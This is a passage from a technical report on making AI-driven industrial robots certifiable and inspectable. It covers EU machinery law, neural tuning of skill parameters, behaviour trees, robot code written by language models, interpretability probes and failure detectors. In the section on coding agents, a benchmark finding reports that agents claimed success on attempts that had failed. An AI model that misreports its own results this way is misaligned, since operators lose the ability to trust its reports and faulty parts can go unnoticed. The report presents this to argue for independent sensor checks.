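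An operator that becomes the manufacturer has to assess the modified machine, declare that it conforms and keep the documentation for at least ten years. It does not have to repeat tests on parts of a line that the change doesn't affect. The documentation could be the hardest part if the supplier won't disclose how it trained the original network. Importers and distributors face a stricter rule, because they become manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change requires no new guard.

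The second condition lets operators plan ahead. According to a recital, the risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. An integrator could therefore describe in advance which parts a retrained robot may handle, up to what weight, at what speeds and forces, and which safety checks have to follow retraining. Engineers already adjust conventional programs within similar certified ranges. An operator that expects frequent product changes should ask for such a description before buying. It would remove much of the legal uncertainty about retraining, but it would not reduce the production cost of retesting the robot's performance.

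### Machinery and the AI Act

Until July 2026, certain AI systems in machinery were due to come under both EU machinery law and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including those that serve as safety components in some products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a different part of the Act, where most of those requirements do not apply directly.

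The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are rules that the Commission can adopt under powers in an existing law, unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

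The main argument for the change was that requirements overlapped. A European Parliament summary describes the change as removing the overlap while keeping an equivalent level of health and safety. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, also attributes the change to a wish to avoid overlaps and conflicting interpretations.

TÜV AI.Lab had argued in March that existing product laws contained little for the AI Act to duplicate. It examined the twelve groups of product laws then in the same part of the AI Act and found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of them and only a few in the twelfth, machinery. It warned that moving all twelve out of the AI Act's direct reach would leave AI in these products unregulated for at least five to ten years, because writing and applying new rules for each sector would take that long. It added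 that the rules might never come, since Parliament's proposal did not require anyone to write them.

The final law addresses much of this objection. It moved only machinery, and it requires the Commission to write the replacement rules by the date the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in products start to apply. The move therefore creates no gap if the Commission is on time, but it may be late, given the delays to its guide. It is also unclear how closely the new requirements will follow the AI Act, since they only have to "reflect" it.

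The July law also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Legislators explain that systems used solely for automation or better performance do not meet this test. A component that performs no safety function still counts if its failure would endanger people. The fenced picker should fall outside the definition on both grounds, but a picker that works next to people without separate protection might fall within it.

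The dispute over frozen networks also affects which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk. The Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment. If a frozen person-detector that an integrator builds for its own cell doesn't need assessment by a notified body, the new AI requirements may not apply to it either.

### Standards for AI in machinery

Manufacturers normally show compliance by following harmonised standards, but few of these cover AI. In April 2026 officials and standards bodies were reviewing about 670 older machinery standards for use under the new Regulation, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission planned to restrict the legal effect of standards that don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI. The revised ISO 10218 can still help an integrator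 with fences, speeds and stopping functions.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety. In the most critical class, AI can make decisions within a safety function, as the person-detector does. In the least critical, the AI is separated well enough that it can't affect any safety function, which is what an integrator would try to show for the fenced picker. The report gives only guidance, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to build on it with requirements that engineers can apply. Neither document creates a presumption of conformity by itself.

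Until harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act where they cover the relevant requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says that manufacturers without suitable harmonised standards must still assess the risks using current technical standards, and should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. In January 2027, an integrator with a learned person-detector will therefore have to justify the design largely by its own arguments and tests, while one with a fenced picker can rely much more on established standards.

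The United States has no general federal counterpart to the CE marking for industrial robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 instead requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An American plant that retrains its robot therefore doesn't have to work out whether it has become the manufacturer under a law like the Machinery Regulation, but as the employer it remains responsible for its workers' safety.

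## Robot programs that people can still read and edit

An integrator can describe in advance how far an operator may adjust a robot only if the controller has quantities to adjust. In BANSAI, a 2024 proposal by Alt and colleagues, these quantities are named numbers in an ordinary program that the robot runs, and neural networks only help to choose them.

### A program and its neural copy

The ordinary program is a series of skills, which are reusable robot actions with named parameters. One common skill is spiral search, in which the robot presses a part down and moves it in a widening spiral until the part drops into the hole. Two robotics firms used this skill in the Google connector study. An engineer sets the pushing force, the speed, the size of the spiral and the distance between its turns, usually by trial and error.

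*Robot Program Parameter Inference via Differentiable Shadow Program Inversion* (Alt, Katic and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that BANSAI uses to find better parameter values. Each skill has its own neural network, which takes the skill's parameters and the starting position and predicts the gripper's position, the contact force and the probability of success for each moment of the motion. The network learns from recordings of the skill running with various parameter values, so nobody has to demonstrate the task.

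A conventional motion planner calculates the path the robot would take if it touched nothing, and the network predicts only the corrections to that path, such as the moment when the part drops into the hole. This greatly reduced the amount of training data needed. The end position predicted for one skill becomes the starting position for the next, so a chain of these networks forms a copy of the whole program.

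Tuning then works as follows:

1. Run the current parameters through the copy to get a predicted motion.
2. Score the prediction with a cost that the engineer has chosen, such as cycle time plus a penalty for failures.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the change in cost for a small change in each parameter.
4. Move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeat, typically a few hundred times.

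The calculation changes the program's parameters and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training uses it to change the weights. The real robot doesn't have to move during the search, and the engineer can choose a different objective without retraining the copy. The new values then go back into the ordinary program.

### Tuning an insertion

Suppose a cell inserts a connector with a spiral search, starting with a force of 5 N, a speed of 10 mm/s and a search radius of 1 mm. The position of the hole varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm in each direction. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the chance that the hole lies outside a radius of R millimetres is

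e^(−R² / (2 × 0.5²)),

which is 13.5 percent at 1 mm but only 0.03 percent at 2 mm. With 0.2 mm between turns, the average search takes 0.68 seconds at the smaller radius and 0.79 seconds at the larger one. The difference is small because the robot stops searching as soon as the connector drops in.

If a failed insertion delays the plant by 20 seconds, a reasonable quantity to minimize is the average search time plus 20 seconds times the failure rate. The table shows how small changes to the starting values would affect this quantity. The first row follows from the formula. The other two are assumptions, because the effects of speed and force depend on friction and the shape of the parts, and the neural copy would have to learn these effects from recordings.

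| Small change | Failure rate | Average time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius + 0.1 mm | −4.6 points | +0.04 s | −0.89 s |
| Speed + 1 mm/s | +0.5 points | −0.06 s | +0.04 s |
| Force + 1 N | −1 point | No change | −0.20 s |

The optimiser would therefore widen the search, press a little harder and slow down slightly. It recalculates the gradient after every step because the effects change. Beyond 2 mm, for instance, a wider search prevents almost no further failures. The engineer gets three new numbers and can accept, change or reject each one.

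### Why the certificate can stay in place

Alt and colleagues give two reasons why this kind of tuning should fit the existing approval routine. First, the neural copy never controls the robot, so the acceptance tests and safety certification cover the same kind of program as before. Second, the optimiser, like an engineer during ramp-up, can adjust values within a certified range without a new certification. For example, if an assessor has accepted forces of up to 10 N, that approval already covers 8 N, whether a technician or an optimiser chose it.

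The argument is convincing, although it comes from a supplier and not a certification body. It requires something outside the neural copy to enforce the limits, because the optimiser would otherwise exceed them whenever that improved its objective. The certified range also has to cover combinations of values, such as the highest speed with the heaviest part.

Certification covers only safety. New parameters can still spoil parts, so the plant has to repeat its performance tests, and showing 99 percent reliability takes 299 trials without a failure. BANSAI also keeps retuning the program during production as parts and tools wear, which makes this testing harder. If the parameters change every day, the plant never builds up a long record with any one set. It could retune only when performance drops, or test the program at the edges of a narrow parameter range and let the optimiser work inside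 it.

### What the tuning achieved

In one of the 2021 experiments, a robot had to touch a surface with a chosen force. This is hard to set by hand because the actual force depends on the robot's speed and on how the surface gives way. With tuned parameters and the standard motion command of a UR5e arm, the nine average errors on rubber, a circuit board and foam ranged from 0.15 to 2.76 N, which was 36 to 92 percent smaller than with random starting values. Only four of the nine averages were well within 0.25 N of the target, although Alt and colleagues write that the forces were on most surfaces. On rubber, the average error was 1.43 N for a 5 N target, so an engineer should leave a generous margin below any force limit.

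Another experiment used a spiral search to find holes in a circuit board. The copy learned from 50,000 simulated searches and 2,500 real ones. A human expert's values already worked well, but the tuned values nearly eliminated failures. The results depended heavily on what the optimiser minimised. When it minimised only path length, it found values that made the robot stop searching too early.

Few production lines could spare 2,500 experimental runs. In *Heuristic-free Optimization of Force-Controlled Robot Search Strategies in Stochastic Environments*, Alt, Katic and colleagues (2022) reduced the number to 128 by first training the copy on 1,000 simulated patterns of hole positions, then adjusting it with the real runs. Those runs can come from normal production with unchanged parameters, which would take about two hours at one cycle a minute.

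A UR5 arm inserted a tightly fitting cylinder into a hydraulic valve under six patterns of position error. The tuned spiral search succeeded almost every time and did better than a search using a human expert's fixed values. A simple rule that fitted the spiral to the valve's true positions worked about as well, but a plant would have to measure those positions first.

The results were weaker when conditions kept changing. In a simulation where the holes drifted steadily, the best version of the method cut the failure rate from 67.9 percent without retuning to 31.8 percent. This is a large improvement on a deliberately difficult task, but the failure rate is still too high for any plant to accept.

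### Twelve users and an unfinished system

Alt, Zahn and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Interaction in Industrial Robotics*, tested an interface that guides people through the tuning. Twelve people who knew robotics, eight of them new to AI, used it to improve a program that fits a gear onto an axle in a small gearbox. All twelve could build a dataset, train the network and get predictions from it. They rated the interface useful, but didn't fully understand a chart of how strongly each parameter influenced the network's predictions.

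In the doctoral dissertation *Neurosymbolic Robot Programming*, Alt (2025) adds that the novices needed 32 minutes on average and the AI experts 43, apparently because the experts explored the system out of curiosity. Both groups found it comparatively hard to tell whether the system was behaving correctly. That is a weakness in a tool meant to keep people in control, although users can still check its suggestions on the robot. In separate interviews, experienced programmers struggled most to express their goals as a weighted cost, like the 20 seconds per failure in the example above.

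All twelve participants had a university degree, so the study can't show that a shop-floor technician could use the interface. It also can't show that the interface saves time, because nobody tuned the same program by hand for comparison.

In 2024 the team had tested the components of BANSAI separately and was working on a complete version. In the dissertation Alt defended in February 2025, BANSAI is still a "conceptual framework". By then, software connected its parts to ArtiMinds' commercial programming tools, and the team had demonstrated the tuning steps on the gear task. But that demonstration did not take a cell through certification, ramp-up and long operation, so the most attractive claim for industry, that tuning can continue without new certification, was still untested.

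### Behaviour trees

BANSAI tunes the numbers in a program, but some problems call for a different order of steps or a second attempt after a failure. A behaviour tree makes these decisions visible. It arranges skills and checks in a branching structure, and each of them returns success, failure or "still running". A small tree for inserting a connector could look like this:

```
Sequence
    Pick up connector
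    Fallback
        Insert by spiral search (force 8 N, radius 2 mm)
        Insert by learned policy
    Check that connector is seated
```

A sequence runs its entries in order and stops if one fails. A fallback tries its entries in order until one succeeds. Here the robot starts with the spiral search and uses the learned policy only if the search fails. If the final check fails, the sequence fails, and the cell can call a person.

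An engineer can replace the learned policy by changing one line. The other skills share no weights with it, so they need no retraining. This is a big advantage over fine-tuning a single network, which can disturb skills that worked before.

To fit into the tree, the new policy must still be able to start from wherever a failed spiral search ends, leave the connector where the next skill needs it, and signal success only when the insertion has succeeded. Errors in that signal caused both failures on the Neuromeka motor line. After a swap, the integrator should therefore fully test the new skill and the steps just before and after it, but can probably spot-check the rest.

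AI can help with the work of building a tree. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) reports a study in which 60 people used six versions of a graphical editor. Those with the full AI assistant scored significantly higher than those who worked by hand. The assistant working alone for the same amount of time did significantly worse than people using it. Some users found a weaker version of the assistant more confusing than helpful, and one would rather fix the tree personally than "fix the broken AI solution". The result supports using a format that both people and software can edit, though the study did not test how people maintain trees over years.

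### Code written by language models

A language model can also write the robot program. *Code as Policies* brought this idea to robot manipulation in 2022. Its programs called human-written functions for seeing and moving. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out that an engineer can read and edit such a program before it runs, and that writing it requires no robot training data.

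In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined how much the early results depended on the functions, some of which did a large part of the job, such as stacking objects in a given order. They tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks. As they replaced the convenient functions with more basic ones in stages, success fell each time. With only basic functions and a single attempt, no model matched the programs of human experts, which succeeded 88.5 percent of the time after debugging.

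The team then built a stronger coding agent, a system that writes a program, runs it and revises it. It used several language models, received written descriptions of what had changed in the scene, and could reuse nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

Fu and colleagues also compared this agent with VLAs on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO. In half of the tests, objects had swapped places. In the other half, the instruction named a different object from the one in training. The table gives success rates in percent:

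| Change and task group | OpenVLA and π0 | π0.5 | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, "object" tasks | 0 | 17 | 22 |
| Objects swapped, "goal" tasks | 0 | 38 | 26 |
| Objects swapped, "spatial" tasks | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| New instruction, "object" tasks | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| New instruction, "goal" tasks | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| New instruction, "spatial" tasks | 0 | 1 | 14 |

The coding agent did clearly better with new instructions, probably because its program searches for whatever object the instruction names. With swapped objects, π0.5 did better in two of the three groups. All of these rates are far too low for a factory. The VLAs do much better on the tasks they were trained on, where π0 and π0.5 succeed in at least 94 percent of attempts. That figure is more relevant to a plant that always makes the same product, while the table is more relevant to one that often changes its instructions.

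Coding agents have improved since then. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 25 simulated tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents had ordinary camera images but no depth sensor and no ready-made functions for finding or grasping objects. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, succeeded in 73.3 percent of its attempts. Claude Opus 5 reached 49.3 percent, and the weakest agent 2.7 percent. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), where agents had to handle an object identified by its location, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate, 51.4 percent. These benchmarks use different tasks from LIBERO-PRO, so the scores can't show whether coding agents have overtaken VLAs.

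The agents in CodeActionBench are also slow. Astra was the fastest, but its median attempt still took about eight minutes because it kept looking at new images and revising its program. Writing the program while the robot works loses much of the benefit of readable code, since an engineer can't review the program before the robot starts.

A plant could instead have the agent write the program once, test it and then freeze it. The frozen program would run without delays from the language model, but without the model to look at the scene and correct mistakes, the code would need its own checks and its own way of finding parts. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model in simulation and tested its programs on a real arm. The arm lifted a cube in 84 percent of 25 attempts and stacked one in 76 percent, compared with 92 and 84 percent for human-written programs. These results are encouraging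 for generated code, but cubes are easy to handle.

Agents can also report success when they have failed. Astra did so in 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 when it ran in the benchmark's standard software. A factory should therefore use a sensor or a test station to check that the part is in place, rather than rely on the agent's report.

### What a readable program leaves hidden

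A readable plan does not guarantee that the robot can carry it out. In *Vision-Language-Policy Model for Dynamic Robot Task Planning*, Wang, Ly and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn instructions and camera images into a structured list of predefined skills. In pick-and-place tests on mobile robots, one version produced a workable plan in 92 percent of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 72 percent. Most failures came from perception or execution, so reading the plan would not have revealed them. Across three kinds of household task, success rates ranged from 68 to 84 percent. Wang and colleagues compared the model with VLAs only by listing features, so these figures don't show which approach is more reliable.

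The skills that a program calls may themselves be neural networks. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes several systems in which a language model calls VLAs as tools. A technician could easily read a line such as `pack_bag()`, but would not learn from it why the robot picked up two bags. In another system, coding agents trained policies that succeeded 99 percent of the time on delicate tasks such as organising a box of pins. The agents' code is readable, but the trained policy that controls the robot is a neural network.

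Even a fully written program may use a neural network to find objects. On the BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark, the three strongest agents acted on the wrong object in 23 to 29 percent of episodes. A clearly named skill can also have an unsafe implementation. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* notes that the skills in earlier coding systems carried out their motions regardless of obstacles.

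Length is also a problem, because a language model with only basic functions needs many lines for what one good skill could do. Conventional code has the same weakness. Kraft and Rickert, who designed a programming interface for smaller manufacturers, observe that another programmer often struggles to understand the reasons behind parts of a traditional robot program. Named skills help because an engineer can test each one separately and then read the program as a short list of steps.

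In BANSAI, the engineer can read that the search radius is now 1.9 mm, but the reason for that value is hidden in the neural copy. This matters less than it would in an end-to-end policy, because the engineer can try 1.9 mm on the robot and change it if the result is poor.

The most serious limit is that somebody has to define the skills. A spiral search has a few meaningful parameters, but it is hard to say which parameters would describe tucking a loose cable under a manual in a transparent bag. BANSAI can tune only the parameters that a skill already has, and Wang and colleagues say their model's fixed set of skills may limit it in unfamiliar surroundings. Plants often consider learned control because they need to handle cloth, cables and bags. For these jobs, a mixed design like Neuromeka's is more realistic.

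### Changes without retraining

The table shows what an engineer could change in each design without retraining a controller. The behaviour tree in this comparison uses a learned skill for insertion and conventional skills for everything else. The last column assumes that the program calls only conventional motion functions.

| Change | Skill program with a neural copy | Behaviour tree with a learned insertion | Code from a language model |
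|---|---|---|---|
| The fixture moves 5 mm | Enter a new coordinate | Enter a new coordinate for the approach; the learned insertion may adapt or may need retraining | Enter a new coordinate, or nothing if the code finds the fixture by camera |
| The robot must press less hard | Lower the force value | Possible if the learned skill has a force setting or the robot enforces a limit | Lower the force value |
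| The plant wants a check after insertion | Add a skill | Add a check to the tree | Add a few lines |
| A four-pin connector joins the line | Adjust the search, if a spiral still works | Swap in an existing skill for that connector | Adjust the code, if the existing functions are sufficient |
| The robot must push loose cables into a box | Only if someone can write a suitable skill | Only if a suitable trained skill already exists | Only if someone can write a suitable function |

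If the engineer significantly changes the program's structure, the neural copy in BANSAI may need retraining on new recordings before it can suggest good values again. The robot can keep working in the meantime because its own program doesn't depend on the copy, and the engineer can tune the new step by hand.

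## Reading and monitoring a neural policy

When nobody can write a suitable skill for a job, such as pushing loose cables into a box, a plant may have to use an end-to-end network. Researchers are trying to make these networks easier to inspect. Some look for meaningful quantities inside the network, some train it to write a plan before the robot moves, and others add a detector that warns when an attempt is going wrong. An engineer who finds a crooked housing in the fixture would want to know what caused it and what to change.

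### Finding a feature and changing it

Each layer of a VLA turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied one part of each layer whose output is a sum of fixed vectors:

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ.

Training fixes the vectors w. The strengths a depend on the current image and instruction.

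A VLA starts out as a network that produces words, so a researcher can calculate which words each vector makes more likely. One vector in the network underlying π0 makes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. Häon and colleagues counted a vector as meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 words followed a pattern. Meaningful vectors were about as common after robot training as before it, even though the trained network outputs only actions.

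Researchers steered the robot without retraining the network. They chose a group of vectors whose words related to a concept such as "slow" and held the vectors' strengths at a fixed value while the network ran. In simulation, the arm moved about 28 percent further on average with "fast" groups than with "slow" groups.

They also tested a version of π0 on a UR5 arm, after fine-tuning it on 75 episodes of carrying a toy penguin at various heights and 120 episodes of carrying a toy seal at various speeds. Each setting had 10 runs. The "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the slowest motions, and both had more effect than adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference. The speed result is indirect because the robot carried out only the unmodified commands. The computer recorded what the steered network would have commanded.

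This gives an engineer a control that has no units and may work in only one direction. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks.

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fit a linear formula, called a probe, that estimates a measurable quantity from the model's activations. If the estimate leaves a permitted range, the method makes the smallest change to the activations that brings it back within range. Suppose there were only two activations, x₁ and x₂, and the probe estimated the gripper's height in centimetres as 3x₁ + 4x₂. If the estimate is 12 cm and the upper limit is 10 cm, the method lowers x₁ by 0.24 and x₂ by 0.32, which reduces the estimate by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2 cm.

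In tests with π0.5 in simulation and on a physical robot, this method kept the robot within its limits more often without spoiling the task, and added only about 1 percent to the computing time. Of these methods, it is the closest to a setting a technician could use. But it enforces the limit on the probe's estimate of the gripper's height, which may differ from the actual height.

### A correct label with the opposite effect

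*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the policy's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. In OpenVLA, about 40 to 50 of 16,384 features were active at a time.

A program then compares each feature with recorded facts, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name if one of these facts is true at least 90 percent of the time the feature is active. It keeps the name only if this also holds in episodes that were not used to choose the name.

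The team tested some names by holding the named feature at a high value in simulation. For 12 of 14 motions in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent.

In π0.5 the effect was reversed. The feature labelled +x accurately predicted motion in that direction, but holding it high reduced the share of +x steps from 36 to 6 percent. A feature labelled −x, which predicted motion less reliably, raised that share to 100 percent when held high, and the robot then failed every attempt at its task. The +x label can still be correct as a description of what the feature predicts, just as an air conditioner's high power use is a good sign of a hot day even though turning the machine up cools the room.

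Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with probes, but Buurmeijer and colleagues used them to steer π0.5 successfully. The results may be compatible, because the reversal occurred in the part of π0.5 that generates motion, while the successful steering changed the part that processes images and text. An engineer would have to test each control on the robot before relying on its label.

Features can suggest why a robot failed. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the network estimated the bowl's position wrongly or commanded the grip too early. If the "closing next" feature is active but the "gripper near bowl" feature isn't, that suggests the network commanded the grip too early.

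### Plans written before the motion

Some VLAs output a plan in ordinary language before they generate motion. A technician could read the plan without special tools, but it helps only if the robot follows it.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, tested this in simulation. They trained π0 to list the steps of a task, the steps already completed and the next step. On familiar tasks the written plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the motion didn't carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot picked up the cream cheese.

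Their remedy has three steps:

1. The network generates 10 candidate motions for the next step of the plan.
2. Copies of the simulator calculate the result of each one.
3. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first motion that passes.

This check raised success on familiar tasks by 8 percent, to between 94 and 97 percent. When the viewpoint and background changed, success was only 45 percent, although the next-best method was more than 17 points lower. The check can't produce a better candidate if none of the 10 works.

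The simulator also let the method predict each result almost perfectly. A real cell would need a learned model or a detailed simulation to do this, and prediction would be particularly hard for transparent bags with loose contents.

A plan that matches the robot's motion may not have caused it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) therefore distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the network produced the action.

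*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests whether a policy's written reasoning affects its actions by changing the text. The researchers gave a VLA called DeepThinkVLA an instruction that named the wrong object, then replaced its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction. In simulation, this recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction, so the text did influence the motion. The influence was strongest on tasks where the instruction, not the scene, determined the goal.

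Some edits have no effect, though. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports tests in which DeepThinkVLA's actions responded to changed object names but not to changes in the order of steps or in spatial terms. An engineer could perhaps correct the robot by changing "soup" to "butter", but writing "5 mm further left" might do nothing.

The written plan gives a plausible but coarse account of a fault. If a VLA wrote "task complete" while a cable still stuck out of a box, an engineer would have a useful clue. But if the plan was "place the housing in the fixture" and the housing landed crooked, the plan would be correct but wouldn't help explain the error.

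### A score that stops the robot

Failure detectors flag failures without explaining the robot's motion. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that uses activations from a VLA's last layer. It learns from recorded attempts that people have labelled as successes or failures, whereas a shield checks commands against written rules.

In one version, a small network turns the activations at each time step into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector keeps a running total. Training pushes the total up in failed attempts and down in successful ones. Conformal calibration on additional successful attempts sets a threshold for each time step. When the total exceeds the threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

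The researchers tested SAFE on a physical Franka arm with 13 tasks, such as putting a lid on a pot, and recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. The detector scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one 86.8 percent of the time on tasks it had trained on and 64.2 percent of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50 percent.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE on another Franka arm after changing the lighting, objects, clutter and wording. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With the π0 policy, SAFE scored 0.41, while a rule that predicts failure every time scored 0.73. That rule scored well only because more than half the attempts failed, and it would be useless in a working cell, but SAFE's score is still low. Adding attempts under varied conditions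 to the detector's training and calibration raised SAFE's score to 0.54. With a second policy, the same change raised it from 0.75 to 0.81.

A detector can also work without examples of failure, which a plant may not want to produce. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals. One measures how far the activations are from those in the training data. The other compares successive chunks of commands. A VLA usually replans before it has finished a chunk, so the old and new plans overlap. If they repeatedly differ on where the gripper should go, the attempt is probably going wrong. The second signal needs only the commands, so a plant could use it even if the supplier gives no access to the network.

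The team tested the detector on six physical tasks, with about 80 attempts per policy. Its performance varied widely. On a scale where 1 means it can catch every failure without a false alarm, it scored 1.00 for one policy on a kitchen task but 0.63 for π0.5 on a task with cups.

### Ten needless stops a shift

At one cycle a minute, a detector that raises a false alarm in only 2 percent of successful cycles would still stop a cell almost ten times in an eight-hour shift. If a person needs two minutes to check and restart the cell each time, the plant loses about 19 minutes, or 4 percent of the shift. AgiBot reported a smaller loss from all stoppages combined on its tablet line.

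Whether the detector is worthwhile depends on how often the robot fails. The table assumes that the detector catches 80 percent of failures and that the only delay from a caught failure is the two-minute stop. The last column shows how long a delay an uncaught failure must cause for the detector to save time overall.

| Robot's failure rate | Failures per shift | Caught | False alarms | Break-even delay per failure |
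|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 38 | 8.6 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 7 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 9.6 | 52 minutes |

The same detector is therefore more useful on an unreliable robot. On a reliable one it is mostly a nuisance, unless failures are very expensive. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, there are 25 false alarms for every real one, and staff would probably start to ignore the alarms. A plant could make false alarms less disruptive by sending the flagged product to inspection and letting the robot continue, but then the detector would no longer prevent damage.

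Research monitors are often set to allow more false alarms than a plant could accept. *Foresight* (2026) uses a nominal false-alarm rate of 10 percent for its physical robot, which would mean about 48 needless stops a shift. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest score from 19 successful attempts, which gives a rate of 5 percent, the lowest that 19 attempts can support.

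By the same formula, a plant that accepts one false alarm per shift needs at least 479 successful attempts, which a good cell completes in about a day. But a threshold high enough to clear all 479 attempts will also miss more failures.

Calibration limits only false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* points out that calibration doesn't guarantee the detector will catch any failures, and that the limit doesn't cover attempts that succeed under unfamiliar conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that wear, sensor drift or changed surroundings can invalidate the limit.

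### Eleven failures at a toy-sized scale

Ahmed and colleagues developed a monitor that tracks the named features and raises an alarm when their pattern over time looks more like a failure than a success. To explain the alarm, a language model then writes a short note about the features that contributed most to it.

The test used a Franka arm running π0.5 to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The robot failed 11 of 19 attempts, always at the lid. The best monitor caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the 8 successful attempts. The typical alarm came two seconds before the person supervising the robot stopped it, which was roughly when the attempt started to go wrong. Two seconds is usually enough time to stop an arm automatically, but not enough for a technician to walk over and look.

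These figures are only a rough guide. The team fixed the designs of several monitors in advance but picked the best one afterwards, which makes the result look better than it is. The main version did not clearly beat chance. Because there were only eight successes, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 47 percent.

The notes were less reliable than the alarms. The team could check the notes for 8 of the lid failures, and only 3 were right about the kind of failure. The most common mistake was to confuse a lid that the robot never grasped with one that it grasped but didn't place. An engineer would look for those faults in different parts of the motion. In a second task, stacking cups, the language model was right about 4 of 10 failures and described at most 2 of 8 successful attempts as normal.

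For now, the engineer should treat such a monitor as a warning and check the written cause against the video.

### From a correct explanation to a repair

Engineers who have explained an error in a neural policy can still have much work to do to fix it, whereas in a RAPID program, finding that `position1` is 5 mm off almost completes the repair.

Suppose the monitor correctly shows that the network commanded the gripper to close too early. An engineer could suppress the "closing next" feature, but the experiment with π0.5 shows that such a change can have the opposite effect or ruin the task. It would be safer to block the closing command until a distance sensor detects the part. The monitor's explanation helps the engineer choose this rule, but the rule operates outside the network and works only if a suitable sensor can detect the part.

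Explaining a failure can also rule out some repairs. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that probes could still recover the model's grounding, its link between instruction and scene, with over 99 percent accuracy. The fault was in a later part of the network, which produces actions, so better lighting or another camera would probably not have helped.

A probe like this might have been useful in Erlangen, where the packing robot sometimes picked up two bags at once. The Siemens engineers could have recorded activations from single and double picks and tested whether a probe could distinguish them before the gripper closed. If the probe could, the camera view probably did not cause the double picks.

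Even then, the fix would probably have been more demonstrations and fine-tuning, though a good diagnosis could have shown which situations to record and so reduced the number of episodes needed. Fine-tuning also changes the activations, so a plant would have to recheck any feature names and recalibrate its detector.
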